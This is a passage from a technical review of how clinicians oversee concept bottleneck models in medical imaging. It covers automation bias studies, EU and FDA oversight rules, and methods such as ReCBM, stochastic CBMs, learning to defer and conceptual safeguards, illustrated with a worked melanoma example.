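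Other experiments found no such protection. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Of the 34 studies in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that measured clinicians' decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change in accuracy. But at least one of the gains came from AI support and explanations combined. The evidence so far slightly favours explanations for average accuracy but does not show that they reliably expose errors.

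Clinicians may also recognise a finding correctly and still let a wrong AI output change their decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents assessed breast images while shown a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A clinician could similarly correct every concept in a CBM and then defer to a risk score that she has reason to doubt.

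### Judging first, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to hide the model's output until the clinician has recorded a judgement. Xu and colleagues compared this order with the reverse. The human-first group answered alone and then saw the AI's output, while the AI-first group answered with it and then reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, both for physicians and for the public. But when the AI was wrong, both physicians and the public did worse if they saw its output first.

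Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Showing the AI first raised their share by 8.4 percentage points among the public (not statistically significant) and by 19.0 points among physicians given written explanations. The measure is unreliable for the physicians, because someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would still have a 78 per cent chance of getting two such cases wrong and being counted as deferential.

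Clinicians who form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output may also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. This matters more the better the model is compared with the clinician.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disturbances in sleep recordings, with AI help either from the start or as a check on marks they had already made. When the AI was used as a later check, participants matched individual events better if it explained its output, with a median improvement of about 30 per cent over unexplained output. Checking afterwards also made the total counts more accurate, but it took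 longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. The gains in accuracy are partly due to the study's design, since one of the standards used to judge the answers was also used to train the AI.

The extra work grows with the number of concepts in a CBM. If a dermatologist needs five seconds to enter each of 28 values without seeing the model's predictions, this adds 2 minutes 20 seconds per lesion, or 70 minutes for 30 lesions. Adding this step without allowing more time for it could defeat its purpose, because the pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on the AI when they were hurried.

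Displaying the model's uncertainty is quicker, but clinicians may not use it. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts uncertainty scores next to predictions about blood cells, and they still agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding explanations of the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that the model had marked as doubtful. The paper reports no such improvement for wrong predictions the model was sure of, where a human check matters most. In the throat biopsy study, the model had low confidence in every cancer that it and a pathologist both missed. The less experienced pathologists followed it even though they had received a video tutorial and a written guide. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up warning for such cases.

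### What the rules expect of the clinician

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

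These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Medical devices fall under the later date.

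On 6 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A CBM that reads X-rays or photographs of moles is therefore a device, however clearly it shows its concepts. One of the four criteria for exemption is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation.

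Summaries of the FDA's new guidance differ on how it treats automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of it, while AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns of over-reliance, especially when time is short. An article in the National Law Review helps explain the difference. It reports that the FDA cut most of the language on urgent decisions from its third criterion, but added to the fourth, on independent review, that it will consider time pressure and the level of automation.

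In principle, a CBM fits these expectations well, because it shows the basis of its decision and lets the clinician override it. But both sets of rules concern what the clinician can do. The reader studies show that clinicians who can review and reject an output often don't, and that telling them about the system's limits in advance may not be enough.

### When model and clinician miss the same finding

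Oversight depends on the clinician being right where the model is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on this from a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. Its counts for 5,264 assisted readings imply that the pathologists' unaided diagnoses were wrong in 905 of them, or 17 per cent. The AI was wrong in 120. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the pathologists' unaided diagnoses would also have been wrong in about 21 of those 120 readings, but they were wrong in at least 81.

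The pathologists' assisted diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of the 120 readings. In 12 of these they had been right without the AI, and in the other 81 they had already been wrong. In the throat biopsy study, the model and the pathologist both missed a cancer in 19 readings, and the pathologists had found it unaided in only about five. Having pathologists judge before they see the AI's output could have prevented at most these 12 errors and the roughly five in the throat study. In most of the shared errors, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI and so could not correct it. Some may not be errors, since a model and a pathologist who agree with each other against the reference diagnosis are occasionally right.

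In the melanoma example, suppose the mole has streaks, but the model gives them a value of 0.1 and the dermatologist doesn't see them either. She leaves the value alone, so the risk stays at 0.27 and the patient does not get a biopsy. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, and a hospital that monitors how often its doctors override the model would count this case as agreement.

A second reader who sees the same screen might notice the streaks, but not reliably. In the throat biopsy study, AI support raised agreement between pathologists from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.74, while their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose less, from about 0.68 to 0.73. A second reader who sees neither the model's output nor the first reader's answer is a better check, although a blurred image can mislead both readers. If neither reader catches the error, the correction has to come from outside the image, for example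 from examining the patient, taking a tissue sample or repeating the photograph some months later. To find out how often such errors occur, a hospital would have to give independent readers a random sample of the cases where doctor and model agreed, or follow those patients over time.

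## Models that accept an expert's doubt

A clinician who doubts a value in an ordinary CBM can only replace it or keep it. Training on uncertain labels, as Collins and colleagues did, helps a label predictor use values between 0 and 1, but an intervention still discards the model's estimate. Other designs weigh the expert's input against the other findings or the expert's past accuracy.

### Doubting a value without replacing it

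*ReCBM* presents a model in which an expert who distrusts a concept's value can raise its uncertainty u to the maximum of 1 and leave its probability p unchanged. The model then estimates the concept from related ones, using three kinds of relation learned from the training labels: co-occurrence (two concepts tend to be present or absent together), implication (one concept's presence makes another's likely), and exclusion (two concepts rarely appear together).

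Three gates control this exchange. The source gate sets how strongly a concept influences the others. It is low if the concept is uncertain or conflicts with the value implied by reliable concepts. The receiver gate sets how readily a concept changes, and is high if the concept is uncertain or strong evidence contradicts it. The anchor gate preserves the original prediction if its confidence is high and the related concepts provide little evidence.

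Leaving out a learned step size, each round of updating is

new p = p + r × m × (q − p)

where q is the value that the related concepts suggest, m is the strength of their evidence and r is the receiver gate. After five or ten rounds, the anchor gate mixes the result with the original prediction.

In the melanoma example, suppose the dermatologist marks the model's 0.1 for streaks as unreliable. If the related concepts imply a value of 0.8 and r × m stays at 0.5, the value rises to 0.45 after one round and 0.78 after five. The predicted risk rises from 0.27 to 0.59, although she has not said that the mole has streaks. If the other concepts carry little information about streaks, m is near zero and the value stays close to 0.1. Marking a value as unreliable stops it from influencing other concepts, but the label predictor still receives it.

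### Tests with reversed concepts

The researchers tested the model on white blood cells, the CUB birds and an artificial dataset. In one experiment, they reversed half of the concept predictions and set u to 1 for each reversed value. After the updates, the model correctly predicted 80.1 per cent of the blood-cell concepts and 76.0 per cent of the cell types. Without the relations, these figures were 49.9 and 13.9 per cent, because the model could not correct the marked values. With the relations but without working gates, they were 74.8 and 14.7 per cent. On birds, the full model identified the species correctly 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent without the gates.

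The researchers also varied the share of reversed concepts from none to all. Averaged over these shares and the three datasets, the new model's decisions were right 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 36.1 per cent for the next best model. The comparison favours the new model, because its training included reversed concepts marked in the same way and most of its competitors cannot use such marks.

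The test may also overstate how useful the expert's task is. Nearly all the marked values were wrong, and an expert who knows that a yes-or-no value is wrong also knows the right one. A program that reversed every marked value would have restored the original predictions. The option to doubt a value is more useful when the expert is unsure whether it is wrong, but the researchers did not test what happens when experts mark many correct values.

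In another experiment, they replaced half of the values with 0.5 instead of reversing them, again with u set to 1. Accuracy was 95.3 per cent for cell types and 67.3 per cent for birds. The model did much better with a neutral value than with a wrong one marked as unreliable. An interface could reset a value to 0.5 when the expert strongly suspects an error, although doing this for every slight doubt would discard many correct predictions.

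The paper's supplement tests whether stating doubt about an edit limits its effect. The researchers took cases that the model had classified correctly and reversed one, three or five concepts, chosen for their relations to other concepts and for how strongly they could push the decision towards another class. They made the same edits with u set to 0 (certain) and to 1 (doubtful). The table shows the percentage of cases in which the decision changed to that other class.

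| Concepts edited | Blood cells, certain | Blood cells, doubtful | Birds, certain | Birds, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 20.9 | 48.6 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 29.7 |

Most of these edits were probably false, since the model had classified the cases correctly. Marking three edits as doubtful prevented most of the wrong decisions, but five doubtful edits still changed the cell type in 84.7 per cent of cases. Ordinary mistakes should do less damage than edits chosen for their effect. The protection also depends on people recognising their own doubt, because they enter a confident mistake with u at 0. The tests covered only the two extremes, so the model's response to moderate doubt is unclear.

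### How models represent their own doubt

Several other CBMs represent uncertainty, but mainly the model's own. ProbCBM, the probabilistic CBM from the robot experiments, represents each concept as a normal distribution over possible vectors (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024). In randomly chosen images, Penaloza and colleagues found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty for concepts that were hard to see, though they caution that such examples are limited evidence. When an expert corrects a concept, ProbCBM uses a fixed vector, which can't represent the expert's doubt.

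Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent the log-odds of all the concepts with one joint normal distribution, which captures how uncertain each one is and which concepts tend to vary together. On CUB, the calibration error of the concept predictions was 1.85 per cent, compared with 2.44 per cent for a CBM that treats concepts as independent. A corrected concept still enters the label predictor as a 0 or 1. The researchers leave the user's uncertainty to later work and acknowledge that "human interventions are not always the ground truth".

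CREDENCE, the credal CBM of Mukherjee and colleagues, gives each concept a range of probabilities, from the lowest to the highest estimate of its five concept predictors. The model can use these limits to calculate a range for its final prediction. In the melanoma formula, for example, a probability of streaks between 0.6 and 0.9 gives a risk between 0.50 and 0.65 if the other two concepts are unchanged.

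The model's separate output for ambiguity comes closer to representing human doubt, but it predicts how earlier annotators would have disagreed, not how sure the current expert is. The researchers test interventions using only recorded true values.

In those tests, correcting the concepts with the highest predicted ambiguity raised accuracy on restaurant reviews by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the concepts on which the five predictors disagreed most. The researchers reportedly replaced the top five concepts, which is puzzling because the dataset has only four. If the pattern is real, the most useful corrections are for concepts that people often could not determine, so a real expert might not be able to supply them.

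Ranges would also suit an expert's input, although CREDENCE does not use them this way. A dermatologist who cannot assess streaks could enter a range from 0 to 1, which gives a risk between 0.23 and 0.69. With a biopsy threshold of 0.5, the dermatologist would see that the decision depends on whether streaks are present, which would not be visible after entering a single value of 0.5 for streaks. With many uncertain concepts, however, the risk range could become too wide to be useful, because its limits assume that every uncertain concept takes its most extreme value at once.

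### Spreading a correction to other concepts

A joint distribution also lets one correction update other concepts. In the model by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, an intervention on streaks moves the log-odds for streaks towards the expert's answer, within a 99 per cent confidence region. The log-odds for the veil then move by

(covariance of streaks and veil / variance of streaks) × change in streaks

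Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. For a single correction, the confidence region allows a change of 2.58, so the veil's log-odds rise by 1.55 and its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.54. With streaks set to 1, the predicted risk is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the veil had stayed at 0.20. If the streaks are really hairs, one mistake has produced false findings for both streaks and veil, and the veil finding looks like the model's own prediction.

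*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows how to add such dependencies to an existing CBM without retraining it from scratch. A clinic could therefore introduce both the benefit and this risk into a model it already uses.

Park's tests with wrong answers also show how spreading a correction to other concepts changes the effect of a mistake. The table compares an ordinary CBM, which changes only the corrected concept, with the stochastic CBM and Park's latent class model, which both spread corrections. In this comparison, all three models treat every answer as correct. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over all stages of correction.

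| Answers wrong | Birds, ordinary | Birds, stochastic | Birds, latent class | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, stochastic | Photographs, latent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| 10% | 92.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| 20% | 83.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.3 |

Spreading each correction to other concepts improved average accuracy when all answers were right. When 20 per cent were wrong, the advantage disappeared on birds and nearly disappeared on everyday photographs. The averages probably understate how much spreading helps or harms, because few concepts are left for a correction to update in the later stages. After five true corrections on birds, accuracy was 76.8 per cent for the ordinary CBM, 87.5 per cent for the stochastic model and 96.9 per cent for the latent class model.

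On the everyday photographs, the stochastic model became less accurate after the first few corrections, even though all of them were right. Park attributes this to the method changing the log-odds of a very uncertain concept by a large amount, which can shift the predictions for other concepts in the wrong direction.

Allowing for the user's error rate reduces the spread of a mistake. Park's model does this by calculating the probability that a user answers "present" for an image in a given hidden class as

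(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the concept in that class and ε is the user's error rate. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to class A, where streaks have a probability of 0.9, or class B, where they have a probability of 0.1. If the model treats the expert as infallible, the answer "present" raises the probability of class A to 0.90. With an error rate of 30 per cent, it rises only to 0.66, so the other concepts also change less. At 50 per cent, the answer changes nothing, as it should.

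Park used the same error rate for every answer in a test, but the formula would also work with a different rate for each. A dermatologist who is 70 per cent sure could answer "present" with an error rate ε of 0.3. This would keep her doubt separate from the concept's probability, if her stated confidence is well calibrated.

### Spreading a correction to other patients

A model can also reuse an expert's correction on later images. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) adds a memory to a CBM. When someone corrects the model's mistake on an image, the memory stores the correction with the network's internal description of that image. For each new image, the model looks for the most similar stored mistake and reapplies its correction if the two descriptions are close enough.

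In one test, a simulated expert corrected the model on bird photographs, and the model then received altered copies of them, for example blurred or with parts blacked out. The memory raised species accuracy from 64.8 to 69.1 per cent over the whole set, and from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent on the images where the program reapplied a correction. Training the model further on the corrected data gave a higher overall accuracy, 74.7 per cent, but takes more computation. Altered copies are also much easier to match than different patients. In a harder test, a model trained to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even had to do the same for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and the memory raised its accuracy from 51.0 to 57.3 per cent.

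Steinmann and colleagues assume that the feedback is correct and report no test with wrong corrections. They warn that a malicious user could fill the memory with false entries, but an honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose a dermatologist mistakes hairs for streaks in one mole, and the memory reapplies this correction to the next 30 moles with similar hairs. If the model's other predictions match those in the melanoma example, all 30 risks rise from 0.27 to 0.69, and the mistake leads to 30 further biopsies. A false "absent" could spread in the same way and cause missed melanomas.

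A dermatologist who is wrong about 10 per cent of moles might make scattered mistakes without the memory, but the memory repeats each mistake on the images most similar to the one where it was made. The researchers set the similarity threshold using simulated true corrections, so it does not protect against false ones. However, they point out that people can inspect the memory, and that removing a bad entry is easier than undoing its effect after further training.

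They also suggest combining several similar corrections before reusing them, although this would help less if the same hairs misled every dermatologist.

### Measuring one expert's reliability

The Bayesian combination described earlier needs the expert's confusion matrix. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that this matrix can be estimated by counting the expert's answers on cases with known true labels. The expert does not have to state any confidence. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* reports that the combination can improve accuracy even when either the person or the model is less accurate than the other.

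Collecting enough cases for each person and concept is difficult. Suppose a dermatologist reports streaks in 60 per cent of moles that have them and in 1 of 20 that do not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for her false-report rate runs from about 1 to 24 per cent. If the model gives streaks a probability of 0.5, her answer "present" could justify raising it to anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99, even if the 60 per cent figure is exact. With 5 false reports in 100 moles, the range narrows to between 0.84 and 0.97. For a finding that occurs in one mole in ten, a clinic would need about 1,000 moles to collect 100 that have it.

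A clinic could start its estimate of each dermatologist's accuracy at the average for all its dermatologists, then give the person's own results more weight as they accumulate. This makes early estimates more stable, but at first it hides an unusually good or poor dermatologist.

Getting the true labels is also a problem. A tissue sample can show whether a mole is a melanoma, but not whether a dermatologist should call a pattern "streaks". The reference will often be a panel's opinion, so the matrix measures how well the expert agrees with the panel. The expert must also answer under the same conditions as in daily use, because seeing the model's prediction can change the answer.

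Another approach trains a second model to make the final prediction from the first model's probabilities and the expert's answer. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an earlier system of this kind. Training the second model requires cases with a true label, the first model's prediction and the expert's answer. From these cases, it could learn that the first model and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the Bayesian combination assumes they do not. The clinic would have to refit the second model whenever the CBM changed, but it could reuse a confusion matrix based on the expert's independent answers.

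### Recalibrating stated confidence

If the expert states probabilities, a clinic can compare them with past results. Suppose a dermatologist has often said "90 per cent" and been right 75 per cent of the time. The system could replace her next 90 per cent with 75 before combining it with anything else. Doing this separately for each level of confidence requires many past answers, so a simpler method fits one curve to all of them:

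corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Here *a* corrects a general tendency to report the finding too often or too rarely, and a value of *b* below 1 reduces overconfidence. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a stated 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent and a stated 99 per cent becomes 91 per cent. The formula cannot correct a stated 0 or 100 per cent, because the log-odds are infinite, and these were the most common answers in Collins and colleagues' bird study. A system would need to handle them separately, for example by replacing 100 with the share of 100 per cent answers that had proved correct.

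Fitting two numbers per person requires much less data than filling in a full table, but they can only describe someone who misjudges every concept in the same way. A dermatologist who is overconfident about streaks and too cautious about veils would need separate curves, which take more cases with known answers to fit.

Recalibration also cannot add information that the expert's confidence never contained. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the tendency to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. In some of its datasets, an AI system's confidence was similar whether its answers were right or wrong. A human expert can have the same problem. A dermatologist who is right about 70 per cent of moles and always says she is 70 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify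 which diagnoses are wrong.

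## Models that decide when to ask the expert

The methods in the previous section weigh an expert's answer after she gives it. Choosing which questions to ask her can also limit the effect of her mistakes.

### Asking where the model is unsure

Koh and colleagues' simulated expert corrected concepts in the same order for every patient. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the fixed order with a rule called CooP, which chooses the next question separately for each image. For every concept that nobody has confirmed yet, the program computes

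score = α × uncertainty + β × importance − γ × cost

and asks about the concept with the highest score. Uncertainty is greatest when the predicted probability is 0.5. Importance is the expected change in the probability of the leading label once the concept's value is known. The researchers tune the three weights on separate data.

The printed formula for importance can understate the effect of an answer. It averages the label's probability over the possible answers before comparing it with the current probability, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. In the melanoma example, if the probability of streaks is 0.5 and the other values are unchanged, an answer would move the risk from 0.45 to either 0.69 or 0.23. Their average is 0.46, so the importance is only 0.01.

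CooP nevertheless did clearly better than a fixed order on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5 to 10 per cent over competing methods from five questions, while its results section reports 20 to 25 per cent over any fixed order. Every answer in these tests was the recorded label. For chest X-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and set a penalty of 1, 3 or 10 for asking about each finding, with higher penalties for findings that are harder to judge. The answers about those harder findings were still always right.

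In the paper's own illustration, an expert following a fixed order is asked about a bird's bill shape and wing colour, which are visible in the photograph. With CooP, the expert is asked about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the wing shape, although the wings are closed. The simulated expert can answer because the labels describe the species, but a person looking at the photograph would have to guess.

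Asking the expert about the concepts the model is least sure of has a general problem, because a blurred or hidden feature makes people unsure too. Suppose the model gives streaks a probability of 0.55 and a blue-whitish veil a probability of 0.75. The edge of the mole is out of focus, so the dermatologist is right about streaks only 60 per cent of the time, but about the veil 95 per cent of the time. Choosing the more uncertain concept means asking about streaks, which lowers the chance of a wrong value for that concept from 45 to 40 per cent. Asking about the veil would lower the chance of a wrong value there from 25 to 5 per cent.

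Researchers, including Shin and colleagues (2023), continued to study how to choose questions, and in 2025 Park and colleagues still used uncertainty alone to decide which concepts to correct. But a rule based only on the model cannot account for where the expert is weak or for when more questions do harm, as they did with the 80 per cent expert in *Measuring What Matters*.

### Learning to defer

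Learning to defer trains a model on an expert's past answers as well as on the true labels. In its basic form, the system consists of a classifier, an expert and a selector that decides whose answer to use for each case. Training minimises the share of these chosen answers that are wrong, whether they come from the classifier or the expert. The selector can therefore learn to use the classifier's answer for cases where the classifier is often wrong, if the expert is wrong even more often.

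The general definition in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) also includes a fee for consulting an expert and specifies that the system uses the expert's answer unchanged. Choosing whom to ask is therefore separate from the weighting in the previous section.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the idea to CBMs. Each concept predictor has a third possible output besides "present" and "absent", which is "ask the person". The label predictor has the same extra output, so the model can also hand over the whole decision. Ideally, training would minimise

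loss = Σ { [model answers] × [model is wrong] + [model asks] × (λ + [expert is wrong]) }

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over all the concepts and the final label. The first part counts the model's own mistakes. The second part counts the expert's mistakes and adds a charge λ, between 0 and 1, for every question.

Consider 100 moles that look alike to the model, 70 of which have streaks. If the model answers "present" for all of them, it is right 70 per cent of the time and its average loss is 0.30. Asking an expert who is right 60 per cent of the time gives an average loss of λ + 0.40, so the model should never ask, even if λ is zero. Asking an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time gives an average loss of λ + 0.10, which is worthwhile if λ is below 0.20. In general, the model should ask only if the expert's accuracy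 exceeds its own by more than λ.

An expert who is less accurate than the model on average, like the trainee in the earlier example, can still be worth asking about some cases.

### The loss used in training

Standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly with the model's outputs, and one that only counts mistakes does not. Pugnana and colleagues therefore minimise a substitute, or surrogate, loss. For one concept and one case, its simplest version is

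−log p(true value)
− (1 − λ) × [expert is right] × log p(ask)
− λ × [expert is wrong] × (log p(present) + log p(absent))

The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the true value, as in ordinary training. The second rewards it for asking when the recorded expert was right, but less so when asking carries a higher penalty. The third applies when the expert was wrong, and makes asking less likely by raising the probability of both ordinary answers, including the false one.

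The average loss over the 100 moles is lowest when the three output probabilities are proportional to their weights in the loss. If λ is 0.1 and the expert is equally accurate on moles with and without streaks, the weight for "present" with the 60 per cent expert is 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.74, and the weight for asking is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Output | With the 60% expert | With the 90% expert |
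|---|---|---|
| Present | 46% | 39% |
| Absent | 21% | 17% |
| Ask the person | 33% | 44% |

The model uses the most probable output, so it answers "present" itself when the weaker expert is available and asks the expert when the stronger one is. In general, it asks when the expert's accuracy exceeds its own by more than λ, which is the same rule as under the ideal loss. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimising the surrogate also minimises the ideal loss if the concept predictors share no adjustable parameters and the label predictor is trained independently. Their main experiments use a variant of the formula called asymmetric softmax.

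### Results with perfect and imperfect experts

The first experiments used an artificial dataset of 1,000 cases, 200 of them for testing, and simulated experts with a fixed accuracy. The table shows results for a version of the model that can ask about concepts but cannot hand over the final decision, with λ set to 0. The second column is coverage, the share of predictions the model makes itself. All figures are percentages.

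| Expert's accuracy on concepts | Concept values the model predicted itself | Concept values right | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 100 | about 85 | about 83 |
| 60 | 96.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| 80 | 42.0 | 87.9 | 82.1 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 90.9 |

The model learned when to defer to the expert without being given the expert's accuracy. It almost never deferred to the expert who was 60 per cent accurate. It made good use of the expert who was 80 per cent accurate, who was less accurate than the model on average but more accurate on the cases the model deferred.

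However, the better concept values did not lead to better decisions. Even perfect values, an improvement of about 15 percentage points, raised decision accuracy by only about 8 points. A 3-point improvement in the values might therefore raise decision accuracy by one or two points, which would be hard to detect in 200 test cases.

The full model can also hand over the final decision. With λ at 0.15 and an expert who makes no errors on concepts or decisions, 95.0 per cent of its decisions were right. The model made 83 per cent of the final decisions itself but supplied only 36 per cent of the concept values they were based on. The share of final decisions a model makes itself can therefore make a system look much more automatic than it is. At very low values of λ, accuracy was near-perfect because the model passed nearly every decision to the expert.

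The experiments on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 everyday photographs, used real people's answers about the final label, including their mistakes. Nobody had recorded people's answers about the concepts, so the researchers assumed that these were perfect. On CUB, the annotators' answers about concepts were imperfect and the answers about the species were perfect. The captions of the two result plots have these conditions the wrong way round, but the description of the set-up makes the correct ones clear.

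The 16 concepts for CIFAR-10H are incomplete and cannot, for example, distinguish a deer from a cat. When there was no penalty for asking, the full model, which could ask about concepts and hand over the final decision, was right 98.4 per cent of the time and made about 82 per cent of the decisions itself. Accuracy was 91.9 per cent if it could hand over only the final decision and 90.7 per cent if it could ask only about concepts. A network without concepts that could hand over decisions reached 94.7 per cent. The full model's high score depends on the simulated person answering every concept question correctly. These answers are more informative than they would be in practice because every image in a class has the same concept labels. If the person confirms every concept of a frog, only classes with the same concepts remain possible.

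CUB is the more relevant test for a clinic because its answers about concepts are imperfect. The researchers sampled those answers according to the certainty annotators had recorded, as Collins and colleagues had done. The model that could ask about concepts identified species no better than one that could not. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9 per cent, and Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to people who may be wrong gave no advantage on this dataset.

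Asking people probably brought no benefit because the model was already better than they were. Saralajew and colleagues found that individual annotators match CUB's species-level labels only about 82 per cent of the time. A system that has learned that the model is better should rarely ask, so the lack of benefit is partly a result of the method working as intended. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about experts who know something the model does not.

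For one photograph of a sparrow, the model asked about five of the 112 concepts. The questions were about underparts half hidden by grass, a bill of unclear shape and a back that was barely visible. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one. In two other examples, the person whose answers were recorded was wrong about an upper tail and a belly that the photographs did not show. With learning to defer, a model asks when the person is more likely to be right than it is, even if both are mostly guessing. A penalty for asking helps, because the model then asks only when the person is clearly more likely to be right.

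### What the method needs from the expert

Training these models requires both the expert's answer and an independently established true value for every concept. If a dermatologist answers ten questions about each of 1,000 moles and takes five seconds per question, she needs almost 14 hours. Someone else then has to establish the true values. If the clinic uses the same dermatologist's labels for both, her answers always match the "true" values, and the model learns to treat her answers as always correct. Datasets such as SkinCon, where one dermatologist supplied most of the labels, could easily produce this error.

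The expert's accuracy must also stay the same. Suppose a model learns to pass certain moles to a dermatologist who is right about 90 per cent of them, and a trainee who is right about 60 per cent takes over. Errors on those moles rise from 10 to 40 in 100, while the model alone would have made 30. Fatigue could also cause a single expert to make more errors over a long clinic. Researchers now study such changes as a separate problem, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

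In routine use, a clinic would find it hard to notice the change. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* points out that a system generally does not learn how well an expert would have done on questions it never asked. If a model stops asking a trainee about veils, it gets no evidence that the trainee has since learned to recognise them. To find out, the clinic would have to send the trainee some randomly chosen cases and establish the true answers.

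As with a confusion matrix, the recorded answers must come from conditions like those of daily use. A dermatologist who labels 1,000 moles in a row sees mostly ordinary ones, but in daily use she sees only the moles the model passes on, and she can infer from each request that the case is probably difficult.

Finally, the theory treats the concepts as independent. The model decides separately whether to ask about each one, so it may ask about two findings that nearly always occur together when one answer would have been enough. The ideal loss also counts a wrong concept as heavily as a wrong diagnosis and gives no extra weight to the findings that affect the diagnosis most. CooP, by contrast, accounts for the effect on the decision but not for the expert's accuracy. Pugnana and colleagues leave relationships between concepts and different costs for different questions to future work. They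 expect a concept to be easier for people to supply than a final decision, but the studies of clinicians' agreement suggest that this is often untrue in medicine.

*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a concept-based system that can decide a case itself, leave it to the expert, or decide it together with the expert.

### Abstaining and asking for confirmation

In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) start from the accuracy a clinic requires. Their model decides a case only when it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains. When it abstains, a person is asked to confirm selected concepts, which may raise the model's confidence enough for it to decide.

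The safeguard averages the label predictor's output over all combinations of present and absent concepts, which avoids the error of feeding the predictor fractional concept values. The average assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. With a threshold τ, the model answers "harmless" if the averaged risk is below τ, "melanoma" if it is above 1 − τ, and otherwise abstains. If the risks are calibrated, at least a fraction 1 − τ of its answers will be right.

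To choose a concept for confirmation, the program calculates

gain = q(1 − q) × (risk if present − risk if absent)²

where q is the concept's probability. The square prevents opposite changes from cancelling, as they can in CooP. In the melanoma example, with probabilities of 0.1 for streaks, 0.2 for the veil and 0.9 for the atypical network, the averaged risk is 0.30. The gain is 0.028 for the veil, 0.015 for streaks and 0.002 for the network, so the program asks about the veil.

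Suppose the clinic requires 75 per cent accuracy, so that τ is 0.25. The model first abstains, because the risk of 0.30 lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the dermatologist reports no veil, the risk falls to 0.21 and the model answers "harmless". But if she has overlooked a veil, the risk given the true value is 0.63, and the model should have kept abstaining and left the case for human review instead of clearing it automatically.

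The accuracy guarantee therefore depends on the expert as well as the model. Joren and colleagues restrict their method to concepts that experts can detect correctly, which they explicitly contrast with concepts people may be uncertain about. Confirming a concept then replaces the model's probability with the true value, so the risks can remain calibrated. This no longer holds if the expert makes mistakes. If the dermatologist is right about veils 70 per cent of the time, then by Bayes' rule her answer "absent" should lower the risk only to about 0.255, and the model should still abstain. A safeguard that used this corrected risk would keep its guarantee, but it would decide fewer cases and need a good estimate of her accuracy.

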